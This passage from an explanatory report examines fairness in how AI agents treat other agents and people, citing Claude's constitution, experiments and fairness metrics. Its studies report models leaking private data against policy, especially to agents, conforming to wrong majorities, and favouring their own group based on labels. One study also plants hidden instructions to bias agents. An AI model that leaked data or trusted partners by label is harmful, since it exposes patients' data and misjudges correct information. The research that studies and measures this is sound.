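People may also deserve priority over agents. A nurse can be tired or frightened and has little time to read, while an agent can wait without discomfort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists need and existing rights among the usual grounds for giving people unequal shares. Such differences justify answering the nurse first and choosing gentler words. But if the nurse and E both read a stock count from the same screen, the nurse's count is no more accurate than E's. Nor do these differences justify weaker protection of patients' data when the recipient is software.

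The agent may also be acting for someone in greater need. If the nurse is preparing a monthly report and E is asking for another hospital, whose patient needs saline within the hour, E's request should come first. Whether a request comes from a human or an agent is a rough guide to who is waiting, and better information should override it.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its general-access Claude models to behave, states that Claude should give weight to instructions from its principals. Whether a party is a principal depends on its role in the conversation, not on whether it is a human or an AI. When one copy of Claude directs others, it acts as their principal and should treat the reports they send back as information, even if those reports contain instructions. A partner therefore has no authority over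 Claude merely because it runs on the same model.

Claude need not follow the instructions of agents that are not its principals, such as one negotiating for somebody else. It should be courteous to them if they are courteous, and it may treat them with suspicion if they are clearly adversarial or show ill intent. These conditions depend on how the partner behaves rather than who made it. Under its constitution, Claude should also basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, though it may withhold information.

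Anthropic wants Claude to apply the same core values and judgement to AIs as to humans in the same roles, while remaining "sensitive to relevant differences between humans and AIs". This is close to the rule of treating like cases alike, and it also leaves open which differences are relevant. Anthropic does make one difference explicit, which is that Claude should care about the wellbeing of humans who are not its principals, without requiring them to be polite. The passages on other agents in Claude's constitution do not directly address whether Claude should give a correction from a rival company's model the same weight as one from another Claude. Anthropic also warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution, so only tests can show how Claude treats its partners.

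### Partners that differ in relevant ways

If agent E has been wrong in 30 of its last 100 stock warnings, agent C may check E's next warning before acting. C should not extend that distrust to every agent from E's manufacturer, or to subjects on which E has been reliable. The record itself may also be unfair. Suppose E and F each send 20 correct warnings, and the hospital checks all of F's but only 5 of E's. If the log counts unchecked warnings as wrong, F scores 100% and E scores 25%. C's distrust of E would then seem justified, although it resulted from the hospital checking fewer of E's warnings. A fair record counts only checked warnings, and the hospital needs to check enough from each partner to compare their reliability.

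**A weaker model that needs longer explanations.** Aristotle distinguished numerical equality, which gives everyone the same amount, from proportional equality, which gives each what is due to them. If F can follow a 50-word delivery note and E needs 200 words, sending both 50 words is only numerically equal. Proportional equality means giving each enough to make the delivery correctly. Longer explanations take time and tokens, so there are limits to how much extra help E is due. The agent also needs evidence that E requires the help. Simplifying every message to a model because it is labelled "small" could deprive a capable partner of useful detail.

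E has no clearance to see patient records, so A may refuse to tell it which patient needs the saline. A should give the same refusal to F, which has no clearance either, and to a human clerk at the wholesaler. A can say that it may not share the name, but it should not invent one or claim that no record exists. Missing clearance does not make a partner's other messages less credible. E may know better than anyone at the hospital which batch of saline is faulty.

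### Partners and the people agents decide about

Much research on fairness in groups of agents concerns people who never send the agents a message. Yang-Smith, de Souza Santos and Abdellatif (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering*, reviewed 18 studies and classed half of them as work on reducing bias, such as gender or racial bias. Others dealt with ethical governance or with how agents share influence and responsibility. Only this last topic is close to fairness between partners.

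In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) studied fairness to people outside the conversation. Two agents debated for three rounds how to divide intensive-care beds, ventilators and other resources among eight invented patients. In some runs, one agent had instructions to favour certain demographic groups over clinical need. The other agent was right to resist its proposals, because their content was biased. Fairness to partners depends on how each agent treats the others, but the patients were not partners, so Chaki and colleagues judged fairness by how the agents divided the resources. They argue that evaluators should assess the whole system, since the agents could reach a fairer division together than either proposed alone.

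A group of agents can pass a test of how they treat each other and fail a test of how they treat people, or the reverse. Suppose a lender uses a credit agent and a fraud-checking agent from different companies. The two may take each other's corrections equally seriously and still reject applicants from a poor district because of their postcode. Or the credit agent may ignore the fraud checker for every applicant because of which company made it. This treats a partner unequally but need not disadvantage any group of applicants.

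The two kinds of unfairness can occur together when applicants have their own agents. If the lender's agent acts on corrections only from expensive assistants, applicants who can afford only cheap ones will have more errors left in their files. An evaluator could detect the bias against cheap assistants with an identity swap, but would also have to compare lending decisions to find out whether poorer applicants lose loans as a result.

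## What experiments show about unequal treatment

An identity swap, which changes only the partner's label, can show whether agent C ignored the correction from E, the wholesaler's agent, because of E's label. Adding runs with no label shows whether any difference comes from C favouring its own family or penalising others. Suppose C acts on 80% of corrections labelled as coming from its own family and 60% of those labelled as coming from another. If it also acts on 60% of unlabelled corrections, it is favouring its own family. If it acts on 80% of them, it is penalising the other family, and hiding E's label would make C more likely to act on E's corrections.

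### Seven partners with the same wrong answer

Soffer and colleagues ran identity swaps on 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The nine tasks included science questions, logic puzzles and comparing the lengths of lines drawn with text characters. Each model first answered a question alone. If it answered correctly, it received the question again in a fresh context, along with scripted answers from seven "participants", each labelled with a group. All seven chose the same wrong option and gave no reasons. One sentence in the model's standing instructions stated which group the model belonged to.

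Without labels, the models gave up their right answer for the wrong one in 13.3% of trials. When the participants came from the model's own group, the rate rose to 16.7%, and when they came from another group, it fell to 7.6%. These are averages over three kinds of label:

| Label | Own group | Other group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour (Blue or Green) | 16.4% | 4.2% | 12.2 |
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% | 9.5 |
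| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% | 5.6 |

The model's own group stayed the same within each row, so the gap comes from the participants' labels alone. The largest gap came from the colour groups, which had no meaning, so real differences between models or between AI and people can't fully explain the results. The gaps are much smaller than in people. In a 1990 experiment on which Soffer and colleagues based theirs, people adopted an obviously wrong answer 58% of the time when it came from their own group and 8% when it came from another.

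Two of the changes from the unlabelled rate are not statistically significant: the rise for the model's own family and the fall for human participants. Ten of the twelve models did show the rise for their own family. The most important exception is Llama-3.2-3B, which followed the wrong answer in 40.8% of unlabelled trials and less often with any label. As for the fall, Soffer and colleagues suggest that models may already assume that unlabelled participants in a study are people, in which case adding the word "human" would change little.

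Every participant was wrong, so a model that ignored outsiders scored better whether or not it checked their answers more carefully. It might have ignored correct answers from them just as readily, but the main experiment couldn't test this because the models had already solved every question alone. In the hospital, C is wrong and E is right, so a test in which the partner has the correct answer is more relevant.

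### One correct partner

In a second experiment, Soffer and colleagues had one of the seven participants give the correct answer. When the wrong majority belonged to the model's own group and the correct participant to the other group, the model followed the majority more often, in 21.4% of trials compared with 16.7% when all seven were wrong. When the groups were reversed, the rate fell from 7.6% to 5.2%. A correct participant from the same group as the majority had no detectable effect.

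Without labels, a single correct answer had no such effect, and the average rate stayed at about 14%. A mixture of labels may draw the model's attention to the division between the groups, while seven identical labels give it nothing to compare, but no experiment has tested this explanation. Whatever the cause, a warning from another company's agent could strengthen the error it was meant to correct.

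The effect was larger when the labels indicated whether participants were safety-aligned or safety-audited. When the model and the wrong majority both had the safety credential, the model followed the majority in 23.5% of trials. With one correct participant who lacked it, the rate rose to 35.8%. But the credential was an unverified phrase in the prompt, and passing a safety audit doesn't make an agent better at logic puzzles.

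In all these tests, the models had to answer immediately with a single letter. When Soffer and colleagues asked them to reason first, the models followed an unlabelled majority in 6.7% of trials, a majority from their own group in 8.1% and one from another group in 5.6%. The difference between the groups shrank in both absolute and relative terms, and on average neither labelled rate differed significantly from the unlabelled one. The colour labels still had a small effect, with rates of 8.0% and 4.8%. An outsider's correct answer no longer clearly backfired. Reasoning uses more tokens, so a company that turns it off to save money may bring the bias back.

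### Private data for agents and for people

Unequal treatment can also affect what an agent reveals. El Yagoubi and colleagues gave four models invented personal records, a privacy policy and a request for information. One sentence described the recipient as either a human user of a secure portal or an automated agent in a larger system, and the reply had to be in either plain text or JSON. The researchers tested all four combinations to measure the effect of the recipient separately for each format. They collected 3,464 replies in 222 scenarios from health care, finance, law and company administration, and counted a reply as a leak if it contained personal data that the policy did not permit the model to share.

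| Model | Text, to a person | Text, to an agent | JSON, to a person | JSON, to an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.0% | 91.0% | 69.4% | 59.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 95.5% | 91.4% | 90.5% |
| Claude 3.5 | 89.2% | 96.4% | 80.2% | 90.5% |
| Mistral Large | 94.0% | 96.5% | 90.0% | 92.5% |
| All | 83.3% | 94.8% | 82.6% | 83.1% |

In plain text, all four models leaked more to agents, by an average of 11.5 percentage points. In JSON, the average difference was only 0.6 points, but Claude 3.5 leaked about 10 points more to agents and Llama 3.3 about 10 points less, and these differences almost cancel out in the average. El Yagoubi and colleagues take the small average as a sign that a structured format protects data, but the results for individual models don't support this as a general rule.

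The increase also varied by subject. In plain text, leaks rose from 59% to 83% in health care and from 79% to 98.7% in finance. In law and company administration, the models already leaked to people in more than 96% of scenarios, so the rate had almost no room to rise.

Besides presenting the recipient as an AI, the agent's description included an identification code and placed it in a technical system, unlike the human user's description. To separate the effect of these details from the effect of being an AI, El Yagoubi and colleagues added a human software engineer with a similar code and a role in a data workflow. In 100 scenarios, GPT-4o leaked an average of 4.2 pieces of data to the ordinary user, 4.8 to the engineer and 5.0 to the agent. Both technical recipients received significantly more than the ordinary user, but the difference between the engineer and the agent was not statistically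 significant (*p* = 0.259). The technical setting may therefore explain much of the apparent difference between people and agents. A controlled check on Llama 3.3 found no significant effect, even though that model had the largest gap in the main experiment.

The leak rates don't show how often models disclose private data in everyday use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to draw it out. In ordinary scenarios, the rate was 12%. There is good evidence that a description of the recipient can change what a model discloses, at least for GPT-4o, but all four models date from 2024, so the results don't show how current models behave.

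### Partners with a stated gender or race

Developers sometimes give agents personas, such as an occupation or a nationality, to make a group's answers more varied. *From Single to Societal* (Li, Liu and Feng, 2025) tested whether a persona's gender or race affects how other agents respond to it. The researchers paired an agent that had a persona with one that had none and made the two disagree about either a science question or a claim such as "police officers should have to wear body cameras". They used the same prepared opening answers for every persona and counted how often the agent without a persona adopted its partner's view.

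On average, this rate differed by 6.7 percentage points between the most and least trusted personas. The highest and lowest of four or five scores always differ somewhat by chance, so this figure overstates the typical bias. But some gaps are too large to be due to chance. In the persuasion task, GPT-4o adopted an Asian partner's view in 78.7% of cases and a White partner's view in 66.4%, although the opening arguments were identical.

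Li and colleagues report that agents place less trust in personas from advantaged groups. Their detailed scores support this better for race than for gender. White personas had the lowest trust score of the four races with all three models on both tasks. Male personas had the lowest score of any gender in four of the six combinations of model and task, but the highest with DeepSeek-V3 on science questions.

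When both agents had personas, they usually deferred more often to a partner that shared their own. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, agents changed their position on a claim in 46.0% of cases when the partner had the same race, compared with 33.7% across all pairs. These agents had instructions to mirror their persona's knowledge and abilities, so they may have been acting out how they expected such a person to respond. The agents without a persona had no such instruction, so their behaviour is clearer evidence of bias towards partners.

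A persona can also change how an agent argues, which complicates tests where agents write their own messages. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) found in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* that agents built on some Ministral and Qwen models held on to their answers more when their persona was Black, older or female than when it was White, young or male. A partner might respond to the firmer argument without any bias about race.

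To remove this effect, Tang and colleagues ran each conversation both with one agent's persona revealed to the other and with it hidden. Suppose a neutral agent adopts a Black partner's answer in 40% of disagreements when it doesn't know the partner's race and in 46% when it does. For a White partner, the rates are 42% and 44%. Revealing race adds 6 points in the first case and 2 in the second, so the label accounts for a difference of 4 points. Comparing only the conversations with revealed personas would give 2 points, because it would mix the label's effect with differences in how the partners argue.

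The researchers produced 8 million transcripts with eight open-weight models, starting the conversations with questions from three fairness benchmarks. They focused on effects that were statistically significant on all three benchmarks. Only three of the 48 combinations of model, personal attribute and role showed such effects, and all three involved GLM 4.7 Flash. It became more receptive when its partner was identified as Black rather than White, whether the partner was a person or a person's AI assistant. It also became more receptive to women than to men when the partner was a person.

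These effects are in the same direction as the race result of Li and colleagues, but seven of the eight models showed no consistent effect. The test is strict, so it can miss small biases or biases that appear only with certain kinds of question. The results still suggest that a company should test the model it uses, because a bias found in one model does not reliably predict bias in another.

### Mixed groups and newer models

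Most of the tests so far used scripted partners or pairs. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) let groups of 9 to 25 agents from three to five open-weight model families talk freely. In one game, the agents had to agree on a leader. In another, they voted on which members to remove until only a few were left. The group succeeded or failed together, so no agent gained by supporting its own family.

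The researchers sorted the agents into clusters by who adopted whose votes, then compared the clusters with the labels. A score of 0 means no more overlap than expected by chance, and 1 means an exact match. In the removal game with twelve agents and equal numbers from each family, the score was 0.05 without labels and 0.62 with true ones. When every agent had a false family label, the clusters scored 0.58 against the false labels and 0.03 against the real families. The agents also split into groups when they were labelled with colour names instead of family names. They were therefore responding to the labels, not to real similarities between models.

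Visible labels lowered the success rate in the cooperative games from 96% to 81% and increased the number of tokens by 55%. They slowed agreement even though these games have no right answer and a shared label might seem a sensible thing to agree on. When the agents discussed graduate-level science questions, which do have right answers, and submitted their elected leader's answer, groups with true labels were right about a tenth less often than groups without labels.

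None of these groups included a leading commercial model. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models, some of them recent. Each agent belonged to one of two groups with arbitrary names and divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen measured favouritism as the points given to the agent's own group member minus the points given to the other group's member.

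When the agents could not keep any points, the label alone had a large effect on many models. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, gave its own group 9.6 points more. When agents could keep points, the difference fell to 2.3. Among the twelve OpenAI models with a clear label effect, the median difference fell from about 6 points to about 2. Tests in which agents give up nothing by being generous may therefore exaggerate favouritism.

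OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 showed almost no label effect in either version, with differences of less than half a point. This is encouraging, but a model that divides ten points evenly could still ask only outsiders for proof, and these results don't show whether it would take a correction seriously or protect private data. The models also gave their own group more points after Chen showed them an invented history in which each group had favoured itself. GPT-6 Astra gave its own group 5.6 points more, Sonnet 5.5 gave it 5.7 more and Opus 5.5 gave it only 0.8 more.

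### What may cause it

The best-tested explanation for favouritism is that agents continue a pattern they have observed. Chen varied the invented history and found that favouritism nearly disappeared in all fifteen OpenAI models when everyone in the history had shared evenly. When the agent's own group had favoured the other side, the agent did too. Agents also applied the pattern to strangers, as long as the strangers had a group label. In a hospital, C might learn to neglect E by reading a log in which D had neglected other outside agents.

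An individual's record can outweigh this pattern. In one version, each group favoured its own members, but the partner from the agent's own group had been mean to the agent and the outsider had been generous. Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models then gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured their own group. Rewarding the generous partner is a response to relevant evidence, but group labels interfered with it. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o favoured the outsider when the labels were hidden but slightly favoured their own group when the labels were visible.

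The prompt can also invite favouritism. In Chen's game, deleting a sentence that told agents they would receive nothing cut the share of all-or-nothing splits from more than half to a quarter. If a prompt describes two groups and little else, a model may assume that the task is about group membership. Soffer and colleagues also told the model in their prompts about a group study and its place in it, which may have strengthened the effect. Neither study tested how strongly a model reacts to a sender's name that appears incidentally in a long working context.

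Explanations based on training are still hypotheses. Soffer and colleagues suggest that models learn favouritism from text in which people trust insiders and doubt outsiders. This would fit the result with colours, but they did not test it by varying the training text. They also suggest that training models to defer to people may protect human partners from the penalty for outsiders. The same training could explain the privacy results, because the conversations used to teach models caution mostly involve people. El Yagoubi and colleagues propose that the parts of a network that hold back personal data become less active when the recipient is an agent. Their evidence is a preliminary test on one small Llama model, and they present the idea as a direction for further research.

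Another possible explanation is familiarity, since a model may prefer text that resembles its own. Del Giudice and colleagues measured how predictable each agent's messages were to the others. Messages from a model's own family were slightly more predictable, whether or not labels were visible. But agents adopted votes according to the visible labels, even when the labels were false, so familiar writing played at most a small part in those groups.

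### Hiding who is speaking

If agents react to labels, the simplest remedy is to remove the labels from their context. Del Giudice and colleagues found factions in all 24 experiments with family labels and in none of the 12 without. They recommend that the software directing the agents keep each agent's identity for routing and auditing, but show other agents only the abilities relevant to the task.

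A related remedy is to hide which answers are an agent's own. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested this in *When Identity Skews Debate*, using debates among copies of the same model. In an ordinary debate, the prompt marks each earlier answer as the agent's own or a peer's. When the agent's answer differed from its peer's, the researchers measured how often it switched to the peer's answer and how often it kept its own. On academic questions, the rate of switching exceeded the rate of keeping by 0.608 for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Copies of one model are equally likely to be right, so the agents had no reason to favour the peer's answer. Without the markers, the difference fell to 0.024.

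Choi and colleagues separate an agent's beliefs from its reaction to the markers with the formula

gap = ((*b*ₚ − *b*ₛ) + (*w*ₚ − *w*ₛ)) / *T*

Here *b*ₚ and *b*ₛ are the agent's prior support for the peer's answer and its own, and *w*ₚ and *w*ₛ are the extra weights it gives each answer because of its source. *T* is the total support for all answers after the update. Suppose an agent starts with support of 2 for the peer's answer and 4 for its own, then adds 3 to the peer's and 1 to its own. The total is 10 and the gap is 0, so the agent is as likely to switch as to stay, although it began with twice as much support for its own answer. If it had added 2 to each, the gap would be −0.2, and the agent would usually stay.

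The Identity Bias Coefficient is the gap with markers minus the gap without them. It is 0.2 in this example and 0.584 for the Qwen model. A coefficient of zero means that the markers make no difference, but the agent may still choose the wrong answer.

Removing group labels is not enough to stop favouritism if agents can recognise individual partners. In Chen's game, agents still favoured members of their own group after the labels disappeared, because they remembered which names belonged to which group. When Chen gave the partners new names as well, this favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. But if E has been right in 95 of 100 cases, giving it a new name for every message would prevent recipients from using that record to decide how much to trust it. The hospital's software could instead attach the record without the name, for example "95 of this sender's last 100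 checked reports were correct".

A partner's writing may also reveal its model family. Choi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, showed models a single response, such as a solution to a mathematics problem or a summary of an article, and asked which model family had written it. Many models recognised more than 90% of the texts from their own family. They were much worse at recognising most other families, except GPT, whose writing is probably common in training data. They correctly identified the family of 33.8% of texts from other families when the model that wrote the text had been released before their own training data ended, and 14.9% when it had been released later.

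The high rates for a model's own family may overstate its skill. A model that always named its own family would recognise all of its own texts without being able to tell them from others. The study therefore also reports F1 scores, which penalise such false matches. With five equally common families, always giving the same answer would give an F1 score of 0.33, and GPT models scored 0.37 for recognising their own family's mathematics. An agent that can recognise a partner when asked also may not do so unprompted. Del Giudice and colleagues found that the groups they studied did not split by family when the labels were hidden, even though the messages still carried traces of style.

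Those models were small or medium-sized, and the recognition study found that models with stronger reasoning were better at identifying other families. An evaluator who hides labels should therefore also check whether C responds differently to the same unlabelled correction when it is written in the styles of different families. If it does, hiding E's name will not be enough to prevent unequal treatment.

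## How to measure fairness across conversation partners

An experiment that compares two labels yields two rates, and an evaluator can report the difference between them. An agent in daily use has many more partners, so the evaluator has to summarise many rates. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) distinguish the base metric, which is the rate for each group or partner (such as the share of requests that get a useful reply), from the meta-metric, which summarises how much those rates differ. The choice of either metric can make the same conduct look fair or unfair.

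### Four partners, five summaries

Suppose four partners each send an agent 100 requests and receive 90, 90, 84 and 60 useful replies. The largest gap is the highest rate minus the lowest, or 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. The lowest-to-highest ratio is 0.60/0.90 = 0.67, so the worst-served partner gets two thirds as many useful replies as the best-served. Both figures depend only on the highest and lowest rates. If the third partner's rate fell from 0.84 to 0.60, neither figure would change, even though two partners would then be badly served instead of one.

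The worst-served partner's rate is 0.60, so every partner's rate is at least that high. This figure alone doesn't show whether any other partner's rate is higher.

Jain's index and the Gini coefficient use all the rates. If *x*ᵢ is partner *i*'s rate and *n* is the number of partners, Jain's index is

*J* = (Σ*x*ᵢ)² / (*n* Σ*x*ᵢ²)

The rates add up to 3.24 and their squares to 2.6856, so *J* = 10.50/10.74 = 0.98. The index is 1 when all rates are equal and 1/*n* when only one of the *n* partners has a nonzero rate.

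The Gini coefficient compares every partner with every other:

*G* = ΣᵢΣⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*x̄*)

Here *x̄* is the average rate, 0.81. The differences between the six pairs add up to 0.96, and the formula counts each pair twice, so *G* = 1.92/25.92 = 0.07. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) points out that the two measures run in opposite directions, since perfect equality is 1 for Jain's index and 0 for the Gini coefficient. The directions are easy to mix up. The hospital study by Chaki and colleagues marks a higher Gini coefficient as better in its list of metrics, but a lower one as better in its results.

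### Why 0.98 can hide a badly served partner

Jain's index comes from *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation*, a paper on shared computer systems. When people get either an equal share or nothing, the index is the fraction who get a share. If 10 people out of 100 receive $2 each and the others nothing, the index is 10%. It is harder to interpret when everyone gets something, because it depends on the square of the relative spread (the standard deviation divided by the average). The relative spread of the four rates is about 15%, and 0.15² is only about 0.02, so the index is only about 0.02 below 1.

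The same paper proves a lower limit. If the best-served partner gets at most *K* times as much as the worst-served, the index can't fall below

4*K* / (*K* + 1)²

In the example, *K* = 0.90/0.60 = 1.5, so the index cannot fall below 6/6.25 = 0.96, however many partners there are. *FairTest* (2026), a tool for testing groups of agents that learn from rewards, reports a fairness failure when the index falls to a chosen threshold. Because of this limit, a threshold of 0.9 cannot be reached until the best-served partner gets about 1.9 times as much as the worst-served.

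The index is also the average of the partners' individual scores, which are more informative. Each partner's score is its rate divided by a "fair allocation mark", Σ*x*ᵢ²/Σ*x*ᵢ, which is 0.83 here. The four scores are 1.09, 1.09, 1.01 and 0.72. Their average is 0.98, but the score of 0.72 shows which partner is losing out.

*Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2026) reports the lowest rate alongside Jain's index for this reason. With hundreds of partners, the lowest rate may belong to one that sent only three messages, so a percentile is more stable. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) measures how much agents slow down when they share computing resources, and uses the 99th percentile, the slowdown that only the worst-affected 1% exceed. An evaluator should still look at the partners beyond that limit, since they may be the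 same ones every week.

### Successes, failures and odds

Most of these figures change if the evaluator counts failures in place of successes. The four partners fail to get a useful reply at rates of 0.10, 0.10, 0.16 and 0.40:

| Measure | Useful replies | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Lowest-to-highest ratio | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Jain's index | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.07 | 0.32 |

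Both columns describe the same behavior by the agent. The worst-served partner gets two thirds as many useful replies as the best-served partner and four times as many failures. Failures are the better measure for a recall notice, which the agent must not miss.

The privacy results of El Yagoubi and colleagues show how much the choice of measure matters. The plain-text leak rates were 83.3% to people and 94.8% to agents, a difference of 11.5 percentage points. In relative terms, the leak rate was 14% higher to agents (94.8/83.3 = 1.14), but the share of replies without a leak was 69% lower (5.2% compared with 16.7%).

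The odds ratio is larger still, at about 3.7. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the odds of a leak are 94.8/5.2 = 18.2 for agents and 83.3/16.7 = 5.0 for people. El Yagoubi and colleagues correctly write that describing the recipient as an agent "nearly quadruples the odds of leakage", but a reader could easily take this to mean nearly four times as many leaks.

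Unlike a simple ratio, an odds ratio gives the same size of effect whether the evaluator counts leaks or safe replies, because switching between them only inverts the ratio. However, it doesn't show how common the harm is. A rise from 1% to 3.6% also has an odds ratio of about 3.7, although it adds only 2.6 leaks per hundred replies. If evaluators report both percentages, readers can calculate any of these figures themselves.

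### Allowing for needs and contributions

All these measures treat equal rates as fair, so the evaluator first has to allow for justified differences. The paper that introduced Jain's index suggests dividing what each user gets by what that user needs, and counting anything above the need as 1. One wholesaler's agent, F, could follow a 50-word delivery note, while the other's, E, needed 200 words. If both get 50 words, Jain's index of the word counts is 1, its maximum. But F has 100% of what it needs and E has 25%, and the index of those shares is 0.74.

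The same paper shows that a system can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. In its model of a computer network, every user waits equally long for a response, so the index for waiting time is 1. But if some users are allowed three times as much data in transit as others, the index for data sent can fall to 0.75.

*QoS-Aware Token Scheduling and Private Data Valuation for Multi-Modal Agentic Networks* (2026) adjusts for contributions by dividing each agent's reward by the value of the data it supplied. An agent that supplied nothing gets a rate of zero, which can make Jain's index misleading. If three agents have equal rates and a fourth supplied nothing, the index is 0.75, even though no agent was treated unfairly. It would be better to leave such an agent out of the index and report it separately.

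Low demand causes a similar problem. *Credit Fairness* (2026), a study of shared resource pools, divides each participant's benefit by its entitlement, then compares the lowest result with the highest. By this measure, a participant that rarely asks for anything looks badly treated under any system. The study therefore also compares each participant's benefit from the pool with what it would have had from its own fixed share, and reports how many are worse off in the pool. A hospital could similarly compare the service each supplier gets from a new agent with the service it got before.

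### Gaps that arise by chance

The largest gap between partners is never negative, so chance differences raise its average above zero even when an agent treats everyone equally. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of giving a useful reply to any request, whoever sends it. If four partners send 50 requests each, the largest gap will average about 12 percentage points. With ten partners, it will average about 17 points, because an unusually high or low result is more likely. With four partners and 500 requests each, it will average about 4 points.

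Lum and colleagues show that several common summaries exaggerate differences in this way. For the variance, which averages the squared distances from the mean, the expected excess has an exact formula:

expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

An evaluator can therefore subtract the part of the variance due to chance. In the first example, the observed variance is 0.0204, using the usual divisor of *n* − 1. With 100 requests per partner, sampling accounts for about 0.0014 of it, which leaves 0.0190, so almost all of the variation is real. If the true rates were all 80% and each partner sent 50 requests, the observed variance would average 0.0032, all of it due to chance.

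Evaluators often estimate uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from their data, but this adds a second layer of sampling error. Lum and colleagues developed an estimate that removes both layers. In an income dataset, differences between groups that had looked statistically significant no longer did after this correction.

### Changing only the label

None of these summaries shows why partners get different service. The identity-swap difference isolates the effect of the label:

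*D* = (acceptance rate with label F) − (acceptance rate with label E)

Suppose an agent accepts 70 of 100 messages labelled F and 62 of the same messages labelled E, so *D* is 8 points. Comparing the two decisions on each message gives more information. The agent may have accepted 55 messages under both labels, 15 only under F, 7 only under E and 23 under neither. Its decision changed for 22 messages, but random variation produces changes in both directions, so only the imbalance between 15 and 7 is evidence of favouritism. Chance alone would produce an imbalance at least this large about 13% of the time, so the evaluator needs more messages.

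An overall difference of zero can also hide unequal treatment. If the agent accepts 20% more of F's stock counts than E's, and 20% more of E's recall notices than F's, these differences may cancel out in the total. Evaluators should therefore choose the important types of message in advance and report the difference for each.

An evaluator can also build a baseline, such as the results of unlabelled runs, into the measure. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, do this for agents that predict which students will fail a course. Some agents have a hidden instruction to favour one gender in borderline cases. The researchers' measure, Favor Bias Strength, is

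FBS = (*b*₁ − *r*₁) + (*r*₂ − *b*₂)

Here *b* is the predicted failure rate without the instruction, *r* is the rate with it, group 1 is the favoured group and group 2 is the other. Suppose the favoured group's rate falls from 30% to 22% and the other group's rises from 28% to 31%. The FBS is 8 + 3 = 11 points, 8 of them from the favoured group's lower failure rate. Comparing only the final rates would give 9 points, because the favoured group's rate started 2 points higher.

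In a discussion, the evaluator also has to allow for agreement that was already there. Tang and colleagues use a shift rate, which counts only cases where two agents disagreed in the previous round:

shift rate = times the agent moves to its partner's previous answer ÷ times they disagreed

Suppose an agent starts out agreeing with F on 80 of 100 questions and with E on 50. If it keeps the answers they already agree on and gives way in 30% of disagreements with each partner, it ends up agreeing with F on 86 questions and with E on 65. Agreement differs by 21 points even though the agent gives way to both partners at the same rate.

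### Correct and wrong messages

Overall acceptance rates mix an agent's conduct with its partners' accuracy. To separate them, the evaluator calculates two rates for each partner:

acceptance of correct messages = correct messages accepted ÷ correct messages sent

acceptance of wrong messages = wrong messages accepted ÷ wrong messages sent

Suppose an agent accepts 95% of correct messages and 20% of wrong ones, whoever sends them. If a partner is right 90% of the time, the agent accepts 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 87.5% of its messages. If a partner is right 60% of the time, the agent accepts 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 65%. These overall rates differ by 22.5 points, even though the agent accepts correct messages from both partners at the same rate, and likewise wrong ones.

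Equal overall rates can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose E is right 90% of the time and F 60%, and the agent accepts 80% of messages from each:

| | E | F |
|---|---|---|
| Correct messages accepted | 88% | 100% |
| Wrong messages accepted | 8% | 50% |
| All messages accepted | 80% | 80% |

The agent misses some of E's valid corrections and believes half of F's mistakes. A test needs both correct and wrong messages to show this, because the agent's suspicion of E would look like good judgement if all the messages were wrong, as in the main conformity experiment, and its trust in F would look harmless if they were all correct.

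Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, give the standard versions of these measures for decisions about men and women. They define the equalised-odds difference as the gap in the first rate plus the gap in the second, but their published results match the larger of the two gaps. The gaps in the table above are 12 and 42 points, so adding them gives 54, while taking the larger gives 42. Reporting both gaps avoids this ambiguity and shows which error the agent makes.

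Another possible standard is equal precision, the share of accepted messages that are correct. When partners differ in accuracy, this conflicts with accepting correct and wrong messages at the same rates from everyone. If the agent accepts 95% of correct and 20% of wrong messages from each partner, precision is 97.7% for the partner that is right 90% of the time and 87.7% for the one that is right 60% of the time. To equalise precision while still accepting 95% of the weaker partner's correct messages, the agent would have to accept only about 3% of its wrong ones. A hospital may want that extra caution with an unreliable partner, even though it makes acceptance rates unequal.

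To calculate any of these rates, the evaluator must know which messages are correct. This is simple with planted messages but difficult with ordinary logs, where nobody may have checked the messages the agent rejected.

### Ratings of respect and explanation

An agent can accept the same number of messages from two partners and still be rude to one of them. Binkyte's framework from May 2025 measures this with ratings from 1 to 5 for respect and explanation. After each exchange, a model fills in an evaluation card with both ratings, its reasons and a suggestion for a better explanation. The rating questions come from a scale that psychologists use to study fairness at work.

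The score for agent *i* over *T* interactions is

IFᵢ = Σₜ (*α* × respectᵢₜ + *β* × explanationᵢₜ)

where *α* and *β* are normally 0.5. The score for the whole organisation is the average over all agents. As written, the formula adds up the ratings over time, so an agent with ten exchanges rated 3 scores 30, while one with five exchanges rated 5 scores only 25. Dividing by the number of exchanges corrects this.

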